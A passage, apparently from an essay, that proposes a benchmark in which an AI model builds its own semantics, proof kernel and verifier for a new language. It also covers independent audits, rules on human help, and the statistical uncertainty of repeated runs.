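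The model could use an ordinary computer, an operating system, and a general programming language with its compiler, but not a proof assistant, a solver, a library of proofs or internet access. Nobody can remove what it learned about Lean in training, so the test would measure how well it builds tools with human knowledge rather than from scratch. But because the language to be verified is new, the model can't copy its semantics from memory. The harness is also a tool the model is given, so every entrant should get the same plain one. An easier version would let the model keep Lean and build only the verifier for the new language. This would be closer to practice, since few real projects have a reason to give up Lean.

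The model would have to deliver four things:

1. A semantics for the language.
2. A logic and a kernel that checks proofs in it.
3. A verifier that produces proof conditions, with a proof that those conditions are sufficient.
4. A description of the proof format precise enough for a stranger to write another checker.

The auditors should not work for the company that made the model. They would run thousands of random programs on the emulator and compare the results with the semantics. They would also write a second checker from the description, because a new logic has no independent kernels yet. Lean has several, and de Moura says members of its community ran OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof through checkers they had built. The auditors could also reward rival models for getting the new checker to accept a false claim.

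If the checker accepts a false claim, the model fails, no matter how many true claims it has proved. The auditors should record whether a bug in the kernel or a mistake in the semantics caused the failure, because each needs a different repair.

Organizers also need a rule about help, and should publish every message that people send during a run. Pointing out a missing feature, choosing the next target, supplying an example or picking the better of two drafts would count as help, but restarting a crashed machine wouldn't. By this standard, the agents that wrote LLM2SMT and primo had a great deal of help. A run in which someone helps is still useful if the organizers save a copy of the work just before the first helpful message and score it separately, because the difference between that score and the final one shows how much the help contributed.

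The test needs a fixed limit on time and computing power, since b is the chance of building the tools in time. It also needs to be repeated. If a model succeeded with five of ten new languages, the best estimate of b would be 0.5, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.81. In the COBOL illustration, P could then be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.7. More languages would narrow the range, but each one needs its own manual, emulator, human-built verifier and audit. Organizers could save some of that work by using real languages that nobody has formalized, such as the neglected COBOL dialects, though training data will contain more about those than about new ones.
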